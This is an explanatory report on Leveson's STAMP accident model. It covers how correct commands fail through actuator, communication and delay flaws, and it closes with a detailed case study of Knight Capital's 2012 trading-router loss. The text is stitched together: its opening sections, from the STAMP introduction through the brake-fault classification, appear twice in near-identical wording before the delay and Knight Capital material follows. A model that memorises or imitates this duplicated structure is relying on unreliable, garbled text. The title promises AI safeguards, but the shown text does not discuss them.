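# Correct commands that do not take effect: actuator, communication and delay flaws in the STAMP accident model, from trading software to AI safeguards

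## STAMP and the correct command that does not take effect

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson proposed it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) as an alternative to the usual view of an accident as the last link in a chain of failures. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines issue commands to keep a process within safe limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. The command may have been wrong or missing, or whoever gave it may have lacked information about the process. A correct command may also have failed to take effect because the message was lost, the thing that should have carried it out behaved differently, or the result came too late. Flaws of this last kind have contributed to losses on runways, at sea and on the stock market,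 and they recur in the safeguards that companies and governments put around AI systems.

The chain-of-failures model works well for a tank that rusts, weakens and bursts, but badly for accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a navy pilot who followed his instructions for a test by aiming at the aircraft in front of him and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target. The aircraft's software had a rule to pick another missile when the chosen one was badly placed, so it launched a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about the rule. Nothing had broken, and the pilot had given the correct command.

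### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

The basic unit of STAMP is the constraint, a limit on how a system may behave. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the power must never be on while the access door is open. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so an engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve but cannot tell from that valve alone whether the plant is safe. Something has to enforce each constraint. In the space shuttle Challenger, seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside a joint of the booster rocket, but they failed. Investigators using STAMP start from that failure and ask why the designers chose that seal, why nobody found the flaw during development, and what happened to the warnings from earlier flights and from worried engineers.

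Enforcement happens in control loops. In a simple example, a thermostat is the *controller*. It holds a *process model*, a representation of the state of the thing it controls, here little more than the current and desired temperatures. When the current temperature drops below the desired one, the thermostat issues a *control action*, a signal to start the heating. The signal travels along the *control path* to an *actuator*, which turns the command into an effect. Here the actuator is the switch on the heating element. The heat changes the *controlled process*, the air in the room. A sensor measures the air temperature and returns *feedback*, which the thermostat uses to update its process model. Human controllers fit the same loop, with a mental model in place of the stored numbers.

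Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out the system's state. When a correct command does not take effect, the second condition fails. The other three may still hold, which is why such accidents baffle the people who gave the command.

Real systems stack these loops into what Leveson calls a hierarchical control structure. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts. Higher up, a legislature passes laws, agencies turn them into regulations, and company managers turn those into policy and work instructions. Each layer constrains the one beneath it and receives feedback from it. The automation is therefore both a process controlled by the crew and a controller of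 parts such as the wheel brakes.

Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to confuse control with obedience. In such a diagram, the downward arrow from air traffic control to the crew means only that somebody has provided a way to send instructions. The radio may be dead, or the crew may do something else. Leveson and Thomas add that disobeying is sometimes safer, since a pilot may have to disregard an instruction to prevent a loss that the sender did not foresee. An analyst should therefore count non-compliance as a flaw only after establishing that the command was right.

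STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP before an accident happens. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and finally writes *loss scenarios*, short accounts of how things could go wrong. In this fourth step, the analyst considers both why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not be carried out. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found, plus many more, often involving software. They refer to MIT's own workshops on the method for details, so this claim comes from the method's inventors.

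### Three versions of the list

Leveson sorted the flaws of a control loop into three groups in 2004: inadequate commands, inadequate execution of commands, and inadequate or missing feedback. Under inadequate execution she put three branches:

- communication flaw
- inadequate actuator operation
- time lag

She explained the first group over several pages and inadequate execution in two sentences. One of those sentences gives an example in which safety engineers identify the hazards of a new system and the constraints that would control them, but this information does not properly reach the designers and testers. The example is useful because its control path consists of documents and meetings.

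Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, reduced the causes of accidents to two: the controller did not enforce the constraints, or "Appropriate control actions were provided but not followed." She gave four reasons for the second. The transmission of the command may be flawed. The actuator or a component of the process may be faulty. The process may lack an input it needs from elsewhere, such as power. Finally, the controller may not handle an outside disturbance.

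The last two reasons were new to the list, and a case in the Handbook illustrates the third. In 2013 lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on two aircraft within two weeks. An environmental control system should have cleared the smoke by opening certain valves, but the same battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system. Even a correct command could not have moved the valves, so the smoke could not get out by the intended route.

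The short list no longer included time lag. Leveson still marked "delayed operation" at the actuator in her loop diagram, but she discussed delay mainly as something the controller's decision rules should allow for. The change affects how to classify a late effect. If the lag was known and steady, a controller that ignored it gave its command too late, but if the lag was new or hidden, the fault was in the execution.

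She also noted that in a hierarchy, the actuator may itself be a controller of something lower down. The main actuator of TCAS, the system that warns aircraft of an impending collision, is the pilot, who may not respond. The missile software was also this kind of actuator, as was the landing logic at Warsaw in 1993, which withheld braking that the pilots had asked for. An actuator that makes decisions can go wrong in all the ways a controller can, including by acting correctly on a mistaken model of the situation.

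The 2018 Handbook has the fullest list of these failures. Leveson and Thomas divide them between the control path and the process, and within each they separate a command that is *not executed* from one that is *improperly executed*. Their running example is the command "Brake" for an airliner's wheel brakes, which a computer, the Brake System Control Unit, can apply automatically after touchdown. The table pairs each line of their list with a scenario. The pairing is this report's, and so are the examples in italics, which fill the four lines that had no brake scenario.

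| Where | What happens | Brake example |
|---|---|---|
| Control path, not executed | Controller sends the command, actuator does not receive it | A wiring error stops the signal, or an attacker blocks it |
| | Actuator receives it and does not respond | The actuator has failed |
| | Actuator responds, but its action does not reach the process | *A valve opens, but the line to the wheel has burst* |
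| Control path, improperly executed | Actuator receives the command in the wrong form | *A corrupted signal asks for half the braking* |
| | Actuator receives it correctly and responds inadequately | The actuator is slow, and braking is insufficient |
| | Actuator responds adequately, but the process receives the action in the wrong form | *Pressure reaches the wheels on one side only* |
| | Controller sends nothing, actuator responds as if it had | A hydraulic valve fails and the brakes come on during take-off |
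| Process, not executed | Process receives the command and does not respond | Hydraulic pressure is too low, or an earlier command put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the control unit |
| Process, improperly executed | Process receives the command and responds improperly | The brakes come on, but the wheels skim over a wet runway and the aircraft does not slow |
| | Process receives nothing and responds as if it had | *Brakes that seized on an earlier flight drag during take-off* |

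Two of the lines describe an effect that occurred without a command. They belong in the list because giving no command was the correct decision, and the system acted anyway.

The Handbook then suggests possible causes for each line. Messages can arrive late, garbled or out of order. An actuator can fail or lose power. It can also receive conflicting commands from another controller, apply the wrong priority rule to them, be configured incorrectly, change over the years, or meet conditions that nobody anticipated. Several of these causes involve an actuator in good working order. For security, the Handbook also has the analyst ask whether an adversary could cause each line, for example by blocking the command or injecting a false one.

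Leveson and Thomas do not claim that this list is complete, although they call their categories of unsafe command, discussed below, "provably complete". They write that scenarios "might include" these items, and they end each set of causes with "or other problems". The list is a prompt for the analyst, and a case that fits none of its lines would not refute the theory. They also warn against using it as a checklist of single faults. "Loss of power" on its own is hardly a finding, because the scenario has to explain how the loss of power combines with everything else to produce the hazard.

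Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal procedure with four fixed classes of scenario, in response to a complaint that this step felt ad hoc. Classes 1 and 2 explain unsafe commands. In class 1 the controller has correct information but acts unsafely, and in class 2 the feedback misrepresents the state of the process. By elimination, scenarios that start from a safe command belong to classes 3 and 4.

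### A wrong command or a failed execution?

The Handbook defines an *unsafe control action* as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". This can happen in four ways: the controller does not give a command that the situation requires; it gives one that is dangerous in that situation; it gives a suitable one too early, too late or out of order; or it stops one too soon or continues it too long. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, so braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off.

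Two different faults can leave an aircraft without braking during the landing roll. In the first, the brake control unit never sends the Brake command, which is an unsafe control action. According to the Handbook, this can happen because the wheel-speed signal may momentarily read zero while the anti-skid function is working, and the unit's process model then registers that the aircraft has already stopped. In the second, the unit registers the landing correctly and sends the command at the right moment, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the actuator. This is inadequate execution. The Handbook traces both faults to the same hazard, insufficient deceleration upon landing, but they need different repairs. A better rule for interpreting wheel speed would not fix the wiring, and new wiring would not make the first unit send the command.

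When braking starts late, the classification depends on where the delay occurred. If processing inside the control unit delays the Brake command, the Handbook classifies this as an unsafe control action, because the command left the controller too late. If the command leaves on time but a slow actuator delays the braking, the fault is in execution. An investigator therefore needs to know both when the controller sent the command and when the wheels began to slow.

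Some cases fall on both sides of the line, because an actuator can itself be a controller. Suppose a crew asks for braking and the automation does not apply the brakes because its sensors do not show the aircraft on the ground. For the crew, a correct command was not executed. One level down, the automation failed to give a command that the situation required. Both descriptions are true, and the choice between them depends on whose command one is following. I think this overlap correctly places the problem where the two layers meet, so I would not call it a weakness in the classification.

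## STAMP and the correct command that does not take effect

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson proposed it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) as an alternative to the usual view of an accident as the last link in a chain of failures. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines issue commands to keep a process within safe limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. The command may have been wrong or missing, or whoever gave it may have lacked information about the process. A correct command can also fail to take effect because the message did not get through, the person or device meant to carry it out did something else, or the result came too late. Flaws of this last kind have contributed to losses on runways, at sea and on the stock market,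 and they recur in the safeguards that companies and governments put around AI systems.

The chain-of-failures model works well for a tank that rusts, weakens and bursts, but badly for accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a navy pilot who, following his instructions for a test, aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target. The aircraft's software had a rule to pick another missile when the chosen one was in a poor position, so it launched a live one. No part had broken, and apparently nobody involved knew about the rule.

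### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

The basic unit of STAMP is the constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour, such as that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart or that the power must never be on while the access door is open. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve but cannot tell from that valve alone whether the plant is safe. Each constraint has to be enforced by something. In the space shuttle Challenger, seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside a joint of the booster rocket, but they failed. An analyst using STAMP starts from that failure and then investigates why the designers chose that seal, why nobody found the flaw during development, and what happened to the warnings from earlier flights and from worried engineers.

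Enforcement happens in control loops, and a thermostat is a simple example. The thermostat is the *controller*. Its *process model*, which represents the state of the thing it controls, contains little more than the current and desired temperatures. When the current temperature drops below the desired one, the thermostat issues a *control action*, a signal to start the heating. The signal travels along the *control path* (Leveson's older name is the reference channel) to an *actuator*, which turns the command into an effect. Here the actuator is the switch on the heating element. The heat changes the *controlled process*, the air in the room. A sensor measures the air and returns *feedback*, which the thermostat uses to update its process model. Human controllers fit the same diagram, with a mental model in place of the stored numbers.

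Leveson uses the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. When a correct command does not take effect, the second condition fails, though the other three may still be met.

Real systems stack these loops into a *hierarchical control structure*. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts. Higher up, a legislature passes laws, agencies turn them into regulations, and company managers turn those into policy and work instructions. Each layer constrains the one below and receives feedback from it. The automation is therefore both a controlled process for the crew and a controller for the wheel brakes.

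Leveson and Thomas warn that control does not imply obedience. In such a diagram, a downward arrow from air traffic control to the crew means only that somebody has provided a way to send instructions. The radio may be dead, or the crew may do something else. They add that disobedience is sometimes the safe course, since a pilot may have to disregard an instruction to prevent a loss that the sender did not foresee. So analysts can count non-compliance as a flaw only after establishing that the command was right.

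STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP before an accident has happened. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and writes *loss scenarios*, short accounts of how things could go wrong. In this last step, the analyst asks both why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, often involving software. This claim comes from the method's inventors, who refer readers to MIT's own workshops on STPA for details.

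### Three versions of the list

In 2004 Leveson sorted the flaws of a control loop into three groups: inadequate commands, inadequate execution of commands, and inadequate or missing feedback. Under inadequate execution she put three branches:

- communication flaw
- inadequate actuator operation
- time lag

Leveson gave several pages of explanation to the first group of control flaws and two sentences to inadequate execution. One of the two describes safety engineers who identify a new system's hazards and the constraints that would control them, but whose findings do not properly reach the designers and testers. The example is worth remembering because its control path consists of documents and meetings.

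Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, reduced the causes of accidents to two: the controller did not enforce the constraints, or "Appropriate control actions were provided but not followed." She gave four reasons for the second. The transmission of the command may be flawed. The actuator or a component of the process may be faulty. The process may lack an input it needs from elsewhere, such as power. The controller may not handle an outside disturbance.

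The last two reasons were new to the list, and a case in the *STPA Handbook* illustrates the need for power. In 2013 two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. An environmental control system should have cleared the smoke by moving valves, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system. Even a correct command could not have moved the valves, so the smoke could not get out by the intended route.

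Time lag dropped out of the short list. Leveson still marked "delayed operation" in her diagram of the loop, but she discussed delay mainly as something the controller's decision rules should allow for. This change affects how a late effect is classified. If the lag is steady and the designers knew of it, a controller that ignores it gives its command too late, whereas a new or hidden lag is a fault in execution.

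She also noted that in a hierarchy, an actuator may itself control something lower down. The main actuator for TCAS, the system that warns aircraft of an impending collision, is the pilot, who may not respond. The missile software was also this kind of actuator, as was the landing logic at Warsaw in 1993, which withheld braking that the pilots had asked for. An actuator that makes decisions can go wrong in all the ways a controller can, including by acting correctly on a mistaken model of the situation.

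The fullest list, by Leveson and Thomas, dates from 2018. It divides the failures between the control path and the process, and within each it separates a command that is "not executed" from one that is "improperly executed". Their running example is the wheel brakes of an airliner, which a computer called the Brake System Control Unit can apply automatically after touchdown. The command is "Brake". The table pairs each line of their list with a scenario. The pairings are this report's, as are the examples in italics, which fill the four lines that had no brake scenario.

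| Where | What happens | Brake example |
|---|---|---|
| Control path, not executed | Controller sends the command, actuator does not receive it | A wiring error stops the signal, or an attacker blocks it |
| | Actuator receives it and does not respond | The actuator has failed |
| | Actuator responds, but its action does not reach the process | *A valve opens, but the line to the wheel has burst* |
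| Control path, improperly executed | Actuator receives the command in the wrong form | *A corrupted signal asks for half the braking* |
| | Actuator receives it correctly and responds inadequately | The actuator is slow, and braking is insufficient |
| | Actuator responds adequately, but the process receives the action in the wrong form | *Pressure reaches the wheels on one side only* |
| | Controller sends nothing, actuator responds as if it had | A hydraulic valve fails and the brakes come on during take-off |
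| Process, not executed | Process receives the command and does not respond | Hydraulic pressure is too low, or an earlier command put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the control unit |
| Process, improperly executed | Process receives the command and responds improperly | The brakes come on, but the wheels skim over a wet runway and the aircraft does not slow |
| | Process receives nothing and responds as if it had | *Brakes that seized on an earlier flight drag during take-off* |

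Two of the lines describe an effect without a command. They belong in the list because the correct decision was to give no command, and the system acted anyway.

Leveson and Thomas then suggest possible causes for each line. Messages can arrive late, garbled, or out of order. An actuator can fail or lose power. It can also receive conflicting commands from another controller, apply the wrong priority rule to them, be configured incorrectly, change over time, or meet unanticipated conditions. Several of these causes can affect an actuator in good working order. For security, they also have the analyst ask whether an adversary could cause the problem in each line, for example by blocking the command or injecting a false one.

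The list is not presented as complete, unlike the categories of unsafe command discussed below, which are called "provably complete". Scenarios "might include" the listed items, and each set of causes ends with "or other problems". The list works as a prompt for the analyst, and a case that fits none of its lines would not refute the theory. It also comes with a warning against using it as a checklist of single faults. "Loss of power" on its own is hardly a finding, because the scenario has to explain how the loss of power combines with everything else to produce the hazard.

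Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal procedure with four fixed classes of scenario, in response to a complaint that this step felt ad hoc. In class 1, the controller acts unsafely despite having correct information, and in class 2, the feedback misrepresents the state of the process. Both classes explain unsafe commands, so by elimination, scenarios that start from a safe command belong to classes 3 and 4.

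### A wrong command or a failed execution?

Leveson and Thomas define an *unsafe control action* as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". This can happen in four ways: the controller does not give a command that the situation requires; gives one that the situation makes dangerous; gives a suitable one too early, too late or out of order; or stops one too soon or continues it too long. Because safety depends on context, the same command to brake can be appropriate after landing and dangerous during a normal take-off.

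Two different faults can cause the same hazard, insufficient deceleration upon landing. In the first, the brake control unit sends no Brake command during the landing roll, which is an unsafe control action. One possible reason is that the wheel-speed signal may momentarily read zero while the anti-skid function is working, so the unit's process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft has stopped. In the second, the unit correctly detects the landing and sends the Brake command at the right moment, but a wiring error prevents the command from reaching the actuator. This is inadequate execution. The first fault requires a better rule for interpreting wheel speed and the second requires corrected wiring, and neither repair would fix the other fault.

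Late braking can result from an unsafe control action or a fault in execution, depending on where the delay occurs. If processing inside the control unit delays the Brake command, the command leaves the controller too late and counts as an unsafe control action. If the command leaves on time but a slow actuator delays the braking, the fault is one of execution. An investigator therefore needs to know both when the controller sent the command and when the wheels began to slow.

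Some cases fit both categories, because an actuator can also be a controller. Suppose a crew commands braking and the automation withholds it because the sensors do not show that the aircraft is on the ground. The crew gave a correct command that had no effect, while the automation, one level down, failed to give a command that the situation required. Both descriptions are true, and the choice between them depends on whose command is being traced. The problem lies in how the two layers interact, so an analysis of only one layer will miss part of it.

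A command that does not take effect can also lead to a wrong decision later, because a controller that gets no feedback on whether the command worked may assume that it did. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a brake control unit withholds a Brake command because its process model wrongly records an earlier one as successful. Human operators can make the same mistake when feedback is poor. Leveson recounts that in several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, indicators were wired to show whether power had reached a valve, and operators took this as evidence that the valve had moved.

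### Three kinds of delay

Even a sound control path takes time, and Leveson distinguishes the delays by where they arise in the control loop. *Dead time* is the interval between the command and the actuator's first response. The *time constant* describes how slowly the process responds once the actuator is working. *Feedback delay* arises because sensors may take readings only at intervals, so changes reach the controller late. On the runway, dead time runs from the Brake command to the actuator's first movement, the time constant describes how gradually the aircraft slows, and feedback delay lasts until the control unit's next reading of the wheels.

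If a process approaches its new state exponentially, the share of the change completed after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the time constant. The change is about 63 per cent complete after one time constant and about 95 per cent complete after three. With a dead time of one second and a time constant of four seconds, a command therefore takes about 13 seconds to achieve 95 per cent of its effect.

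Dead time and time constants require a controller to act before the need arises. Feedback delay requires it to predict when an earlier command has taken effect, because otherwise it may repeat a command that is already working. The upper layers of a hierarchy face the same difficulty over longer periods. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind the technology they govern. The common remedy is to delegate control to lower layers that get their information sooner. This shortens the delay but leaves more of the execution to people who make their own decisions.

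A command that takes effect late can do more harm than one that never takes effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical interlock to hold the bomb bay door open while he was in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close, but the interlock held it open. When the worker released the interlock several hours later, the old command took effect and the door killed him. The command was arguably unsafe when they gave it, since he was in the way, but the delay made an otherwise harmless mistake fatal.

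### Four questions

An analyst can locate the flaw in a given accident by asking four questions in order. The same questions apply whether the command is a brake signal, a radio clearance or a company's rule for an AI model.

1. **Was the command right?** If it was wrong, missing or badly timed for its context, the case is one of unsafe control action. The judgement has to rest on the situation at the time, and on one chosen controller in the hierarchy.
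2. **Did it arrive?** The actuator has to receive the command, and in the form that the controller meant. With human actuators, receiving includes understanding.
3. **Did the actuator act as the controller assumed?** An actuator may have failed, or it may have worked exactly as built while the controller had a wrong idea of how that was.
4. **Did the effect come in time?** Dead time and slow processes belong here, and so do missing power, low pressure and wet runways, since a process that never responds has missed every deadline.

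## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading router that did not do what its operators assumed

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers still held software that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Seven servers correctly handled customers' ordinary orders to buy and sell shares. The eighth received orders with the same marking but kept trading long after it had filled them. Knight had given the right command to an actuator with its own decision logic, but was wrong about how one copy of that actuator would behave.

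The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how the failure happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### The router and its leftover code

In 2011 and 2012 Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent many of its orders to market through SMARS, an automated high-speed router. SMARS received *parent orders*, such as an instruction to buy 1,000 shares, from other parts of Knight's platform. It then sent one or more *child orders* to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available. It might, for example, split that parent order into ten child orders of 100 shares each. The router needed a running count of the shares already obtained so that it would stop sending child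 orders once the parent order was filled.

Power Peg was an old SMARS function with such a counter. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code for use by another application. This disconnected Power Peg from the counter, and nobody retested the function. Power Peg could still start but could no longer detect when a parent order was full. The fault did no harm for seven years because no order called the function.

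The New York Stock Exchange then announced a Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of trading small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August 2012. Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, reported that the exchange partly meant it to take business from Knight. To let its customers take part, Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace the Power Peg code. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker on each order that selects the code to handle it. They intended to delete Power Peg, so that "yes" would start the retail function instead.

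Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and it had no written deployment procedure for SMARS, although other groups in the firm had such procedures for their systems. So nobody noticed that the eighth server still had only the old code.

### The same flag on seven servers and on the eighth

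When the programme opened, brokers sent Knight orders from eligible customers, and Knight passed them to SMARS with the flag set to "yes".

| Step | Seven updated servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| A parent order arrives with the flag at "yes" | The flag arrives intact | The flag arrives intact |
| The server runs the code tied to the flag | The new retail function | Power Peg |
| The server sends child orders and venues execute them | As intended | As intended, at first |
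| The executed shares reach the size of the parent order | The server stops | Power Peg has no working count and sends more child orders |

Another part of Knight's order-handling system did register that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS.

Inadequate actuator operation describes the case better than a communication flaw, because a cleaner transmission would have delivered the same flag to the same old code. It could still count as a communication flaw, since the eighth server gave "yes" a meaning that Knight had abandoned. The choice of flag also mattered. If Knight had used a new one, the missed server would probably have failed in a less damaging way, perhaps by ignoring the flag, and Power Peg would have stayed idle.

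Reusing a flag and installing software in stages are both ordinary practices, but combining them is risky. A reused flag is safe only if every receiver has been updated before anyone sends it, and a staged installation deliberately creates a period when only some receivers have been. Between 27 July and the end of the month, having a mix of updated and outdated servers was part of the plan. It became dangerous on 1 August because flagged orders started to arrive while one server still had the old code.

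The same event can also be described at the level of the eighth server, which controlled its own child orders. The server issued an unsafe control action when it kept sending orders that were no longer needed, because it had no feedback on the shares already bought or sold. Both descriptions are correct, but the one at the level of Knight's staff suggests improving deployment, while the one at the level of the server suggests giving the code a working counter of those shares.

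### Forty-five minutes

The eighth server received only 212 small parent orders, but from these SMARS produced over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

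Over the 45 minutes, the router averaged about 89,000 executions and 8.8 million shares a minute, or nearly 1,500 executions a second. The pace must have varied as orders came in and as Knight's staff tried to repair the system, but the SEC published no minute-by-minute figures. Each parent order led on average to almost 19,000 executions.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Many of the sales also broke short-selling rules, because Knight had neither marked them as short sales nor arranged to borrow the shares.

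Knight first put the loss at $440 million, more than its second-quarter revenue of $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Its shares fell 63 per cent the next day. Knight remained independent for less than a year. It merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013, and its longtime chief executive, Thomas Joyce, resigned two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

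### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for an incident of this kind. It relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. Those servers also contained the Power Peg code, so the flagged parent orders that kept arriving now started it there.

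The SEC did not record the team's reasoning, but withdrawing the latest change is a common first response when a system misbehaves on the first day of a new function. The rollback returned the servers to the flag's old meaning, while the systems that marked the orders still used the new one. To undo the update safely, Knight would also have had to stop sending the flag or cut SMARS off from the market.

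The uninstallation was a second failure of execution if judged against Knight's aim of stopping the erroneous orders, because the aim was correct but the action produced more of them. If we consider only the technicians, their command was unsafe, because the uninstallation worked exactly as they intended. They probably gave that command because, in their process model, the fault was in the new code. An accident can therefore pass from one class of flaw to the other within minutes, as people respond to a failed command with a wrong one.

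### Why nothing stopped the router

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for executing customer orders internally, all of which came before SMARS. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed these checks, and the fault arose afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS, such as a comparison with the orders that had entered. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.

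The router did contain one limit, which kept the price of an order within 9.5 per cent of the best price then quoted in the market. But it did not cover orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, and all 212 parent orders were of that type. Even for other orders, it would not have restricted the number of trades at prices within that range.

Knight received a warning an hour and a half before the loss began. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for pre-market trading, which were separate from the 212, caused an internal system to send automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By the 9:30 opening, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in. The SEC regarded them as a potential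 opportunity to find and fix the problem. "Potential" is fair, because a reader would still have had to work out why a function abandoned in 2003 was producing errors in 2012. Nobody used the messages to diagnose the trouble after the opening either.

The unwanted shares then collected in Knight's "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, executions that the firm's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Knight had set the account's gross position limit at $2 million, but the limit was not linked to any automatic control over the firm's total exposure, so SMARS continued to send orders after the account had passed it. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace, they would have exceeded $2 million within the first second.

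At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring tool called PMON. PMON showed positions only after trades had happened and could not block an order. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. During busy periods such as that morning, it also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Officials on the exchange's trading floor also noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

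Knight's systems already shut down trading automatically for certain strategies of one trading group when the group exceeded its profit-and-loss limits. SMARS had no such protection, and the firm's technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Stopping the router therefore depended on people noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding to act while the router completed well over a thousand trades a second.

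### Missing controls or a failed command?

The SEC charged Knight under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers who trade directly on exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset capital limit. In the SEC's account, Knight breached the rule because it had no adequate control at the point where orders left the router, no firm-wide capital limit tied to an automatic block, no safeguards for installing new code or for old code left on servers, and no guidance for incidents. The SEC added that a written rule requiring a second person to check the deployment, or a retest of Power Peg in 2005, could have prevented the incident.

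This framing explains the size of the loss better than a study of the flag does. The missed server caused SMARS to malfunction, but the malfunction lasted 45 minutes because there was no automatic stop, which would have worked even against faults that nobody had imagined. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated quotes from it on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

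STAMP is more useful for explaining why Knight's existing checks missed the fault. Those checks examined the command, which was correct. An analyst who treats the router as an actuator has to ask what would happen if it received a correct order and sent out something else, which leads directly to checking the router's output. STAMP also treats the deployment mistake as a gap in Knight's process model, because staff believed that all eight servers would respond alike and had no feedback to correct them. A second technician reviewing the deployment would have supplied that feedback. So would a rule that each server must report which version of the code it holds before it can receive a flagged order. The SEC did not mention this safeguard, but it follows from the STAMP analysis.

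In STAMP terms, the SEC's rule was also a command, issued to brokers with an initial compliance date of 14 July 2011. Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight satisfied the rule. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. He believed he was certifying that the controls complied, but because of a drafting error the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. So the firm received the regulator's command but acted on it inadequately, and the paperwork that should have provided feedback did not reveal the problem. The SEC lists these failures as separate violations, while STAMP treats them as the same kind of failure as the one in the router,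 one level higher up.

Neither account is a prediction. Leveson and Thomas's 2018 list of causes includes an actuator that is configured incorrectly or has changed over the years, but they published it six years after the event, and nobody can show that an analyst using Leveson's 2011 version would have thought of Power Peg. The SEC also had the benefit of hindsight. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule before this case. The firm also thought that some of the duties the SEC enforced, such as retesting leftover code and having a second technician review a deployment, resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted.

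### What changed afterwards

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and accepted a censure. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it responded to incidents, and how it linked capital limits to the entry of orders "on an automated, pre-trade basis", a link that the 33 Account had lacked.

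The exchanges also added a safeguard outside the brokers' own systems. The SEC held an industry roundtable in October 2012, and Markets Media reported that a main result was the "kill switch", which shuts off a firm's trading to contain an error. Nasdaq announced plans in February 2014 for one that would cut off a member firm when it breached pre-set limits, according to Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014). Such a switch works even if the broker has misunderstood its own software, provided the limits are sensible.

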